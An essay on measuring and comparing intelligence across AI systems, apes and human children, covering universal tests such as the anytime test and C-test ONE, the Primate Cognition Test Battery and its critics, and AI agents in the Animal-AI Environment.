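Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that IQ tests work for people because the designers can assume many abilities that almost all people share. A machine may not have those abilities. It might behave like a person, a rat or nothing anyone has seen, and a programmer can build one that fails easy questions and answers hard ones. There is also no average machine, so testers can't measure a question's difficulty by how many machines fail it. A test that kept only the questions today's machines fail would work like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. It would separate people from current machines without measuring intelligence, and its makers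 would have to replace the questions as machines improved.

### One test for every kind of mind

Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues therefore proposed universal psychometrics, a discipline that would measure the mental abilities of any system. They call the set of all possible test-takers the machine kingdom, which includes people, apes, programs, swarms, and teams of people and computers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, define a universal test as one that keeps the task the same for everyone and changes only the interface. The interface must not reveal part of the solution or hide information in the task. For example, an ape could receive food where a program receives a number, as long as both face the same problem.

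Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already designed such a test. They called it the anytime intelligence test, because the tester can stop at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more precise the longer the test runs. It consists of interactive environments like those of Legg and Hutter, starting with very simple ones. The test adjusts the complexity of the environments to how well the test-taker does, and can adjust their speed in the same way. The score reflects the levels of complexity and speed the test-taker reaches.

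This design avoids wasting time on trivial tasks. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that if a tester drew environments at random with the Legg–Hutter weights, an environment with a complexity of one bit would come up half the time. The anytime test also excludes environments where the test-taker's actions don't affect the rewards. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and acting at random earns 0 on average.

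Because the difficulty adapts, the test can in principle avoid both a floor and a ceiling. But if the test includes speed, the gap ratio depends on how much speed counts relative to complexity. For example, this weighting determines how far a machine that thinks exactly like a person, but a thousand times faster, scores above that person. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer versions of the test with and without speed, and these could give different gap ratios for the same three minds.

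### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified prototype test to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and to a program that used Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation, and corrects the table as it learns.

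Each of the seven environments had between 3 and 9 connected cells, which people saw as coloured squares on a screen. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones, but both characters were shown as neutral symbols, so the test-taker had to work out which was which and where to go. The test-taker had 20 steps in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest.

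The people earned an average reward of 0.237 per step and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). Both earned less when the pattern was more complex. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. The researchers had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of this kind and choosing the best.

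Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the results therefore failed to represent the real difference between it and a university researcher. They warned that a test might work for humans or for machines separately and still be useless for placing both on one scale. If an ape had scored the same as Q-learning, the gap between humans and apes would have been −0.022, and every superintelligence that outscored people would have had a negative gap ratio.

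Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later listed possible explanations. The prototype did not adapt to the test-taker, its patterns were simple and free of noise, and it had no social tasks. They maintained that the prototype was still a universal test, but did not measure intelligence properly. This distinction is fair, and it means giving everyone the same task does not by itself produce a useful scale.

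Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which describes a test called AIQ (Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient). The test generates random programs in BF, a tiny programming language, and uses each as an environment. Short programs come up far more often than long ones, so the average reward over a large sample approximates the Legg–Hutter weighting without the need to find the shortest program for each environment. Legg and Veness used AIQ to compare artificial agents, from one that acts at random to an approximation of AIXI. The score can be estimated in practice, but it still depends on the choice of BF as the reference machine.

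### SuperARC

Language models have revived interest in such tests, because the models soon master tests that people write and may have seen the answers during training. *SuperARC*, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, grades language models without using human performance as a standard. It gives a model sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity and scores how well the model predicts them and how briefly it can describe the rule behind them. A system that can only repeat a sequence has not compressed it, and so has presumably not understood it.

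The leading language models beat most of the others on several tasks, but newer versions often did worse than older ones, and all were far from a theoretical optimum. A system that combined neural networks with symbolic methods outperformed specialised prediction models on a simplified example. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) reports that language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly gave the equivalent of "print the sequence".

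Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC does not check whether a sequence has only one plausible continuation. He also notes that it uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, which removes the shared cultural knowledge that he thinks a test should include.

Since there is no limit to how complex a sequence can be, tests of this kind can contain items that no person could solve. But harder items are useful only if they still contain a pattern for a more intelligent system to find. The most complex sequences are random and have no description shorter than the sequence itself, so the best possible answer is "print the sequence".

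### A language model as the reference machine

C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo's own successor to the C-test, from October 2026, deals with this by starting from the pattern. One language model invents a rule and writes out the series the rule produces, so the answer is known before anyone tries to find it. The test also uses a language model as its reference machine, instead of the tiny computer in the original C-test. The main reference model is Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

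A program is now a phrase in ordinary English or pseudocode that helps the reference machine continue the series. Its length, in bits, depends on the probability the machine assigns to the phrase after reading the start of the series. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits, and less probable phrases are longer. The running time is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the machine processes before it has the answer. As before, the difficulty is the length plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time, for the working phrase that makes this total smallest.

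One series alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday and so on. The model is given 13 terms, which include only four tastes, and the next should be "umami". Without help, Qwen3-14B answered "sweet". The hint "basic tastes" did not change its answer, but "5 basic tastes" did. That phrase takes 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits.

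A much harder series pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers, beginning red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. To get the number for the fourth ball, you multiply its position, 4, by its value, also 4, square the result to get 256, add the digits to get 13, add 4 to get 17, and reverse the digits to get 71. If the final number is even, you also halve it. Qwen3-14B could continue the series only when it had the whole rule, so the difficulty is 302.9 bits. A weak model can grade a problem it could never solve because it only has to follow the rule.

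The generator produced 151 series. After the checks for consistent rules and rival answers, 51 remained that Qwen3-14B could continue with some hint. Hernández-Orallo then gave these 51 series to twelve language models without hints. Each model had three attempts to supply the next five terms, and all five had to be right.

| Difficulty in bits | Number of series | Correct, all twelve models | Correct, six strongest models |
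|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. Because difficulty was calculated using a model that was not tested, this is good evidence that the scale predicts which series will be hard, at least for language models. The models' abilities also had a correlation of 0.87 with a general index of AI capability.

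The strongest model in the trial was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Hernández-Orallo estimates that its success rate falls below one third at 190 bits. The hardest series is at 380 bits, and he calls the range between the two the supra-intelligence window because it leaves room to measure more capable models. But the window contains only ten series. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 3 to 56 percent.

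Some of the difficulty scores are also too high. The search for the simplest phrase stops after a limited number of attempts, so it may miss it. A phrase can also be long because it has to give the small machine a list of facts that larger models have already learned. Two of the ten hardest series were of this second kind, and the six strongest models solved them on most attempts. For the other eight, the success rate across all the models was at most 19 percent.

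### Are the bits a ratio scale?

Hernández-Orallo argues that abilities on this test form a ratio scale. A model's ability is the difficulty, in bits, at which it gets half of the series right, and zero bits is a true zero. If so, changing the reference machine should only change the unit. Abilities measured with two different machines should be proportional, like temperatures on two scales that both start at absolute zero, unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have different zeros.

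He checked this with two more reference machines, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. The abilities of the twelve models correlated at 0.985 or higher between each pair of reference machines. The straight lines he fitted had intercepts of 7, 1 and −3 bits, all within the margin of error of zero. Compared with abilities under Qwen3-14B, those under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times as large and those under Phi-4-reasoning were about the same.

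The gap ratio would be the same on all three scales if they were exactly proportional. We can test this with a weak, a middling and a strong model from the trial. Each model's ability below is the midpoint between the difficulties at which its fitted success rate crosses two thirds and one third.

| Reference machine | OLMo-2-7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
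| Qwen3-14B | 9 | 87 | 160 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 121 | 239 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 78 | 152 | 1.1 |

The ratio hardly changes, a great improvement on the Legg–Hutter measure, where the choice of reference machine can make the ratio almost anything. Which gap is larger still depends on which of the three machines is used, but only because the gaps are nearly equal.

The evidence for a true zero is weaker than the high correlations suggest. Two of the twelve models have abilities close to zero on every scale, so they pull the fitted lines towards zero. Without them, the lines are still compatible with zero, but the margins of error are wider. The 239 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol is an extrapolation, because the hardest series that Qwen3-8B could grade has a difficulty of 190. All three machines are language models that learned from human text, and two are from the same family, so they could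 share distortions.

Even perfect proportionality would not show that every bit represents the same amount of ability. If each ability in one set is 1.46 times its counterpart in another, their squares are also proportional, with a ratio of about 2.13. So we can't use this check to choose between bits and their squares. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, squaring the abilities raises the ratio in the table from 0.9 to 2.4.

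The best argument for using bits is that each one doubles the work that Levin's search would need, so equal differences in bits represent equal ratios of search effort. This gives the unit a definite meaning, which IQ points lack. But people and language models do not find patterns by trying every program, and Hernández-Orallo leaves it to future work to compare the scale with the computing power that models actually use. If gaps were measured by search effort itself, without the logarithm, the upper gap in the Qwen3-14B row would be about 2^73 times as large as the lower one.

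### Where people and apes would stand

No people took C-test ONE, so the claim that its hardest series are beyond human ability is an inference. It is plausible for someone working alone with a pencil, since the snooker series depends on a chain of arbitrary steps that the solver must work out, but it is less clear for a team with computers and a month to spend. The human results from 1998 can't be used instead, because their bits were measured on a different reference machine. A letter series with a complexity of 9 bits on the original test's tiny computer may have a different complexity on a language model trained on millions of such puzzles.

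The trials of all these tests involved only people and AI systems, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe meant theirs for animals too. An ape could not take C-test ONE, which requires English, the calendar and the periodic table. The test with Good and Evil would be easier to adapt because it needs no language. An experimenter could let an ape touch the coloured squares and give it food in place of the green arrow that people saw. The experimenter would also need a substitute for the negative rewards and a way to tell whether an ape with a low score had missed the pattern or lost interest.

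## One test battery for apes and children, and what makes a test fair

Psychologists who study animals have long worked with test-takers that may lose interest or misunderstand what an experimenter wants. Unlike the designers of universal tests, they have also given apes and people the same test, though the people in the largest comparison were toddlers.

The Primate Cognition Test Battery is a set of 16 short tasks, many of which involve finding a hidden reward. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21 with an average age of 10, lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo. The orangutans, aged 3 to 10, lived at a care centre in Indonesia. None had taken the tests before. The battery took each participant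 three to five hours, spread over several days. In most tasks, an experimenter sat behind a table on the far side of a window or mesh panel, and the ape or child chose by pointing.

Herrmann and colleagues compared two explanations of human intelligence. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should outperform apes equally on all kinds of task. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should do better than apes on social tasks but not on tasks about objects, numbers and space. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

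| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, overall** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking it after a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Tracking it after cups change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choosing the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Choosing the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
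| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Finding it by a change in shape | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Telling working tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks, overall** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using someone's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing out a reward to someone | 72 | 74 | 73 |
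| Fitting a gesture to where someone is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Understanding what someone tried to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the children had special social skills, not more intelligence of every kind. But the children also did better than the apes at several physical tasks that depend on an unseen cause, such as using a noise to find a hidden reward. The researchers therefore allowed that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

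The equal totals on the physical tasks depend on the mix of tasks. Chimpanzees were far better at reaching a reward with a stick, which each of them tried only once. Without that task, the children's average is 73 percent and the chimpanzees' is 68.

The social totals depend even more on how the tasks are weighted. Each total is the average of three groups of tasks, and one group contains only the task of copying a demonstrated solution, which had just three trials. The children lead the chimpanzees by 38 percentage points with this weighting, by 28 if all six tasks count equally, and by 19 without the copying task.

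Herrmann and colleagues warn that the percentages mean little, because guessing gives the right answer half the time in some tasks, a third of the time in others and never in the rest. The same lead can therefore reflect different amounts of knowledge in different tasks. Suppose that those who know the answer always choose correctly and the others guess. If the children lead by 24 points, the share of choices based on knowledge was 48 points higher for them in a task with two options, but 36 points higher in a task with three.

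### From toddlers to adults

Chimpanzees and toddlers tied on physical tasks, but the gap between adults could still be large. The children had been talking for about a year and were still years away from school. Herrmann and colleagues think that children's early social skills let them learn language, crafts and mathematics from other people, and that what they learn transforms the rest of their thinking. They expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

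The battery can't show how large the gap becomes because it is too easy for adults. Chimpanzees remember a reward's location 95 percent of the time, so a human adult could lead by at most 5 percentage points on that task. Across all the physical tasks, neither an adult nor a superintelligence could lead by more than 32 points.

Harder questions would show differences among human adults, but the usual ones require language, writing or school mathematics, so an ape would score zero. No battery yet covers both adult apes and adult humans. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists nine studies that compared apes directly with humans. The oldest human in any of them was seven, while some of the apes were over thirty.

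Testing children of successive ages could bridge this gap. Toddlers would take the ape tasks, older children would take those and harder ones, and adults would take the harder ones. This could put apes and adults in one ranking, but the distance between them would still depend on how the researchers spaced the scores, as Bond and Lang found with school tests.

### Contextual variables

An ape can fail a test for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman called such reasons contextual variables. He was discussing experiments in which the reward switches back and forth between two choices. Rats adapt faster with each switch, but the fish did not improve. Bitterman suggested that the fish might have lacked the ability, or that the test might have suited them badly because of the senses or movements it required, how hungry they were, or how much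 the reward appealed to them (quoted in Colombo and Scarf, 2020, *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*).

Differences in the senses can lower or raise a score. In one experiment, pigeons learned to match red with red and green with green, and then did fairly well with yellow and blue. Pigeons see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they could have done well with the new colours without grasping the general idea of matching.

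An animal's body also affects whether a test is fair. When researchers gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to parrots, they had to change some tasks because parrots have no hands. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, the 37 birds, from four species, often did no better than chance, although the same species had succeeded in earlier studies. The birds may lack the abilities the battery measures, or the tasks may not suit them.

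Motivation can affect a score even when the test-taker sees and handles the test materials well. Herrmann and colleagues measured how quickly each ape approached unfamiliar people, objects and rewards. The bolder apes did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. Apes that have spent more time in research also generally do better.

Researchers often lack the information to correct for any of this. Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues, in *Systematic mapping and bibliometric analysis of meta-analyses on animal cognition*, examined 49 reviews that pooled the results of 1,824 studies. The reviews rarely recorded the setting of a task, such as whether the animal was looking for food or avoiding a predator.

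### Systematic variation

Nobody can make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, or find a reward that both value equally. Bitterman therefore proposed varying such conditions systematically, for example by testing fish at many levels of hunger and with many rewards. If the fish succeed under some conditions, they have the ability, but if they fail under all of them, hunger and reward are unlikely to be the reason.

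Colombo and Scarf describe a series of experiments in which a pigeon sees a sample shape, then has to peck whichever of two other shapes matches it. Early studies found that pigeons learned this task but did poorly with new shapes, which suggested that they had memorised the correct response to each display instead of learning a rule. Monkeys did well with new shapes.

Then a team varied how many times the pigeons had to peck the sample before the other shapes appeared. Birds that pecked the sample once or not at all failed with new shapes, while those that pecked it 10 or 20 times succeeded. Colombo and Scarf explain that the extra pecks make the bird treat the sample as separate from the rest of the display.

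A later team's pigeons unexpectedly failed despite pecking 20 times. The team had trained them with two shapes, while the earlier team had used three. Two shapes can appear in only four arrangements, which a pigeon can memorise, but three can appear in twelve. When the later team used three shapes, the birds did as well as monkeys.

An experimenter who stopped after the first failures would have reported a gap between monkeys and pigeons that disappears under other conditions. But there is no clear point at which to stop testing, because nobody had suspected the cause of the pigeons' second failure, and after any failure there may be another condition that nobody has tried.

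### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail extended this reasoning, arguing that contextual variables might explain every known difference in intelligence between species. Until someone showed otherwise, he argued, psychologists should conclude that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" other than humans. He called a difference qualitative if one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, for example by learning faster.

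Macphail made an exception for humans because he thought only humans have a mechanism for acquiring language. If he was right, a chimpanzee and a goldfish are equally intelligent, and the entire gap between apes and humans comes from language. A single scale running from fish through apes to humans would then be misleading, because fish and apes would be at the same point on it.

Colombo and Scarf support half of Macphail's hypothesis. They reviewed tasks such as matching, remembering the order of a list and recalling what happened where and when. They found no good evidence that any nonhuman vertebrate species has a mental ability that another lacks, but they think species differ in degree. Chimpanzees and monkeys learn many tasks more easily than pigeons. For example, a monkey learns the matching rule from two shapes and a single touch of the sample, while a pigeon needs three shapes and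 many pecks.

They suggest that animals differ in intelligence mainly in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions before an ability shows. The idea is attractive because an intelligent animal should cope with a wide range of conditions. But it does not yet give a scale, because without a common unit for the conditions, we can't tell whether needing a third shape is a greater limitation than needing 19 more pecks.

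Other psychologists reconsidered Macphail's hypothesis in the same collection of papers. The editors, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), report in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that nearly all of them agreed that there are no qualitative differences between species, but most rejected the claim that there are no quantitative ones. *Arthropod Intelligence?* gives a counterexample. Primates, unlike pigeons, learn to sort pictures faster when a single feature decides the answer, because they can attend to that feature and ignore the others. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, which also argues for species differences, contrasts Macphail's view with the widely held ecological view that each species evolves mental as well as bodily adaptations to its surroundings.

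The most serious objection is that no experiment could refute Macphail's hypothesis. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that researchers may never be certain that all the conditions suit a species, and Macphail admitted that nobody could list every contextual variable. The hypothesis is more useful as a rule about the burden of proof than as a finding that all these animals are equal. A study may also fail to find a difference only because it was too small. Some contributors to the collection recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour equality over a difference.

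### Did the apes and children take the same test?

Leavens and colleagues think ape researchers have repeated an old mistake in intelligence testing. A century ago, American psychologists found that military recruits with less schooling or with hookworm infections scored lower on intelligence tests. Some of the psychologists concluded that less intelligent people were more likely to leave school and catch hookworm.

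Leavens and colleagues find five differences besides species between the apes and children in comparative studies: their surroundings during the test, their earlier experience with the skills being tested, how researchers recruited them, the test procedure and their age. They find all five in Herrmann's study. The children had grown up in families in which people pointed at things every day. The sanctuary apes had close contact with human keepers but had not been raised in families like these.

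The best evidence that upbringing matters comes from apes raised among people. In an earlier study, children aged two and a half to three were better on average than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had been raised among people and did about as well as the children. Two animals are too few to settle whether upbringing matters, but their results show that an average across apes with different upbringings can understate what some of them can do.

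Small differences in procedure can also matter. In another study, researchers placed toys less than two metres from one-year-old children and food six metres from apes. About half the children pointed at the toys from where they were, but all ten apes first moved as close to the food as they could. The researchers concluded that only humans communicate from a distance. Leavens and other colleagues watched 166 chimpanzees with food about as far away as the children's toys had been, and about half also signalled from where they were.

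De Waal, Boesch and colleagues pointed out in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008) that the children in Herrmann's study sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone and had to learn from a human. In other studies, apes learned readily from familiar apes or from people they had bonded with.

Herrmann's team replied in the same exchange that most of these differences affected the physical tasks as much as the social ones, so those differences could not explain why the apes fell behind only on the social tasks. Only the use of a human experimenter might have hurt the apes on social tasks in particular, and the one study that compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. The apes were also less shy of strangers than the children were.

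This is a strong reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, the apes' lack of practice with human gestures would also lower their scores mainly on the social tasks. Second, even a handicap that applied equally to both kinds of task could lower scores more on the social ones, because guessing could succeed in 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. An ape that had lost interest would still have scored some points by luck on most of the physical tasks.

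Herrmann's team also explained that children in the copying task more often followed the exact method they had seen, while apes often preferred to solve the problem in their own way. They said the task did not test whether apes can learn from others, which they plainly can. So the largest difference in the table, 86 percent against 10, comes at least partly from this difference in preference.

Leavens and colleagues go too far when they write that none of the studies made any apparent attempt to match the surroundings of apes and children. Herrmann's experimenter sat behind a Plexiglas window with the children as well as with some of the apes. Such barriers can affect performance, and *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites an experiment in which dogs were worse at following pointing gestures from behind one. Children aged 18 and 36 months did equally well with and without a barrier,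 but they scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have shown any harm.

In *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons* (2008), Tomasello and Call defend such comparisons more generally. They argue that careful experiments control for most of these problems, and that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer mental skills than wild ones. They say that apes raised by humans have, if anything, more. That claim helps their case against critics who think captivity makes apes look stupid, but it also supports the view that upbringing affects scores.

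The dispute leaves open whether the gap between humans and apes should include differences in upbringing. Comparing a sanctuary chimpanzee with a German toddler shows roughly what each species does in a familiar setting. Comparing the toddler with a chimpanzee raised the same way would show more clearly how much biology contributes to the gap. Researchers can raise an ape among humans, but the comparison would still be incomplete because they can't raise a child without human culture.

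### How steady ape scores are

Most studies test each ape only once, and the typical study of primate cognition has seven animals. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, checked whether such results are reliable. For about a year and a half, they gave the same tasks every two weeks to the apes at Leipzig Zoo. They collected 28 rounds of results from 43 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans.

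Four of the five main tasks measured individual apes well. Their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that does not come from measurement error, was roughly 0.75 or higher, compared with only about 0.5 for the task of choosing the larger of two amounts of food. More than three quarters of the real differences between apes were stable over time, so they did not depend mainly on an animal's mood on the day. Bohn and colleagues replaced a sixth task, in which the apes had to switch to a new rule, because its results were too unstable.

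Average scores were mostly steady too, except on one task. The experimenter hid food in one of two cups and shook the empty one, so the ape could infer from the silence that the food was in the other cup. For most of the first phase, the apes did no better than chance. In the second phase the average rose, mainly because a few chimpanzees suddenly improved and stayed better. A team that had tested these apes only once, near the start, would have found no sign of this ability.

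Species averages are less reliable than the scores of individual apes. The two chimpanzee groups in Leipzig differed largely as if they were separate species. The Leipzig orangutans did best on the non-social tasks, whereas in Herrmann's study orangutans did worst on the physical ones. Only five orangutans took part in Leipzig, and Bohn and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about species from such small numbers.

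Bohn's team has since tested 48 apes on six tasks in 10 sessions. The team again reports, in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), that stable individual characteristics predict performance best. The apes' abilities did not cluster as the team would expect from a human perspective. Others have studied how abilities cluster using factor analyses of Herrmann's data. Bohn told Discover Wildlife, for *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes* (2026), that nobody has built assessment tools specifically for the different parts of ape cognition.

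Much of what psychologists know about apes comes from the same small group of animals. *EVApeCognition*, a collection of data from the Leipzig research centre, covers 150 publications from 2004 to 2021. The data come from 81 apes, 78 of which took part in more than one study. Since experience with research tends to improve scores, these apes may do better than others of their species.

The ManyPrimates project tries to avoid such dependence on one place by using the same method at many research sites. In its main study, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups and let the animal choose a cup immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. *The evolution of primate short-term memory* (2022) reports results for 421 animals from 41 species, none of them human. Scores fell as the delay grew, and closely related species had similar scores. These results suggest that the test detects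 real differences in short-term memory between species, despite differences between sites.

### The size of the human–ape gap

On these tests, two-and-a-half-year-old children score well above sanctuary apes on several social tasks and roughly level with chimpanzees on physical ones. The tests don't measure the gap between adults. Even the gap with children is not a firm basis for the gap ratio, because the ratio depends on which social tasks are counted and how they are weighted. With the original weighting, an AI that got every social task right would be 0.7 times as far above the children as the children are above the chimpanzees. The ratio is 1.0 if all six tasks count equally and 1.7 without the copying task. On the physical tasks, the gap between children and chimpanzees is almost zero, which is too small to divide by.

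The battery also gives very different animals similar scores. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys scored much like apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same of ravens. The parrots that often did no better than chance still matched chimpanzees on the social tasks. Macphail would have expected similar scores. But the scores may also be similar because some of the tasks have a floor close to the apes' level, in which case the battery understates how far ahead the children are.

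A single task with no ceiling can show a much larger gap between humans and other animals. In delayed matching, an animal sees a picture, waits, and then chooses the same picture from a pair. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* notes that birds and mammals can learn to do this almost perfectly with no delay, but that they all get worse quite quickly as the delay grows. Humans can do it without error after a 48-hour delay. This gap does not extend to all kinds of memory, since chimpanzees have beaten people on other memory tasks.

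Unlike the battery, the length of the delay has a unit with a true zero that works for adults of both species. Researchers could record the longest delay at which each test-taker still chooses correctly nine times out of ten. But a memory card would outscore every human on this scale, so scoring far above humans would be weak evidence of superintelligence. And although a delay of two days is thousands of times as long as one of 30 seconds, nobody knows how much of the difference in intelligence between humans and apes that represents.

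## The Animal-AI Environment: tasks from animal research given to children and AI agents

A computer program cannot take part in a physical experiment, so *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) recreates animal experiments in a simulated arena that programs can use and children can play as a video game.

The arena is a fenced square 40 units wide. The player steers a ball one unit wide, which can roll forwards and backwards and turn, and sees the view from a camera on the ball. Green and yellow balls stand for food and earn points. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor costs points and ends the round. The player also loses points as time passes. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) compares this to withholding food from an animal before an experiment so that it looks for food quickly. Experimenters can add walls, ramps,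 tunnels and movable blocks, and can switch off the lights.

The full test has 300 tasks in ten levels. In the first level, the player only has to reach food in an open space, while later levels copy well-known animal experiments. In a detour task, food lies behind a transparent wall, and the player must first move away from the food to reach it. In a copy of the trap-tube task, a classic test of tool use, the player has to knock the food free by pushing one of two blocks, only one of which would knock it into a red zone.

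### A hidden-food task and its shortcut

Several tasks test object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. In one, the player sees a green ball in the middle of a red zone. Then the lights go out, and the ball rolls behind a wall on the left. A player who understands that the ball still exists can work out that it must be behind the wall.

An agent could also pass by going round the nearest wall whenever no food is in view, which requires no idea of a hidden object. A second wall would help to expose this habit, because the agent would then often look behind the wrong one. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of an ability. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) instead estimates a profile of abilities from an agent's results on 69 of the arena's tasks.

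Agents can also learn shortcuts in training. Beyret's team trained one agent on small mazes built on a two-by-two grid until it solved 99 percent of them. It then solved 78 percent of three-by-three mazes but only 41 percent of circular ones. Another agent, which had trained among randomly placed walls and never seen a maze, solved 39 percent of the circular ones, so almost all of the first agent's advantage came from familiarity with one kind of maze.

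### The 2019 competition

The organisers of the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition kept the tasks secret to prevent such familiarity. Developers received the arena and its objects and built their own training courses. They entered more than 60 agents. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

Halfway through the competition, the best agents scored around 40 percent. Beyret and colleagues put human performance close to 100 percent and wrote that some animals had solved most of the tests in their original form. According to them, nematode worms could manage some of the easiest tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solved the hardest. The agent Trrrrr won, and ironbar came second. Trrrrr's developers had rewarded it during training for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps.

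### Fifty-two children and thirty agents

The claim about human performance was an assumption until Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave 40 of the tasks to children aged 6 to 10. The children played at home, using the arrow keys, after a two-minute video and some practice rounds. The researchers compared 52 children with 30 agents from the competition, after excluding 7 children and 24 agents that failed at least two of the four easiest tasks. The comparison therefore overstates the agents' ability more than the children's.

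The children earned 61 percent of the possible points on average, and the agents earned 34 percent. The agents Ironbar and Trrrrr earned 49 percent each, which put them at the 22nd percentile of the children. Children and agents did about equally well on the first two levels, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. Older children did not do reliably better than younger ones. Experience with video games explained the differences among the children better than age did, so the scores partly measure skill with the controls.

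The table shows where each of the two best agents would have ranked among the children, as a percentile.

| Level | What it tests | Ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching food | 97 | 46 |
| 2 | Choosing the better food | 38 | 72 |
| 3 | Getting past obstacles | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | Avoiding danger | 79 | 75 |
| 5 | Spatial reasoning | 33 | 48 |
| 6 | Coping with changed appearances | 1 | 18 |
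| 7 | Moving in the dark | 62 | 74 |
| 8 | Finding hidden objects | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | Comparing numbers | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | Using tools | 32 | 21 |

The agents failed in different ways from the children. Both agents drove into the transparent wall and kept pushing towards the food. The agent Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but not when the agent started there. Two tasks rewarded waiting for better food, and each agent did well on only one, although a general ability to wait should have helped with both.

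The hidden-food results fit the shortcut described above. Ironbar beat the average child when food rolled out of a red zone and behind a wall, but did worse than the average child on two tasks with several hiding places. A habit of looking behind the nearest wall would produce this pattern, though four tasks are too few to establish that ironbar had this habit.

### Language models in the arena

These agents are now old, but a newer type of trained agent did no better. In a 2025 paper, Voudouris and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3, which had achieved state-of-the-art results in Minecraft, on tasks from the test itself. It would still have come only 25th in the 2019 competition, and a program of simple hand-written rules would have come 27th. The researchers think that more training and a better sequence of training tasks could improve these results.

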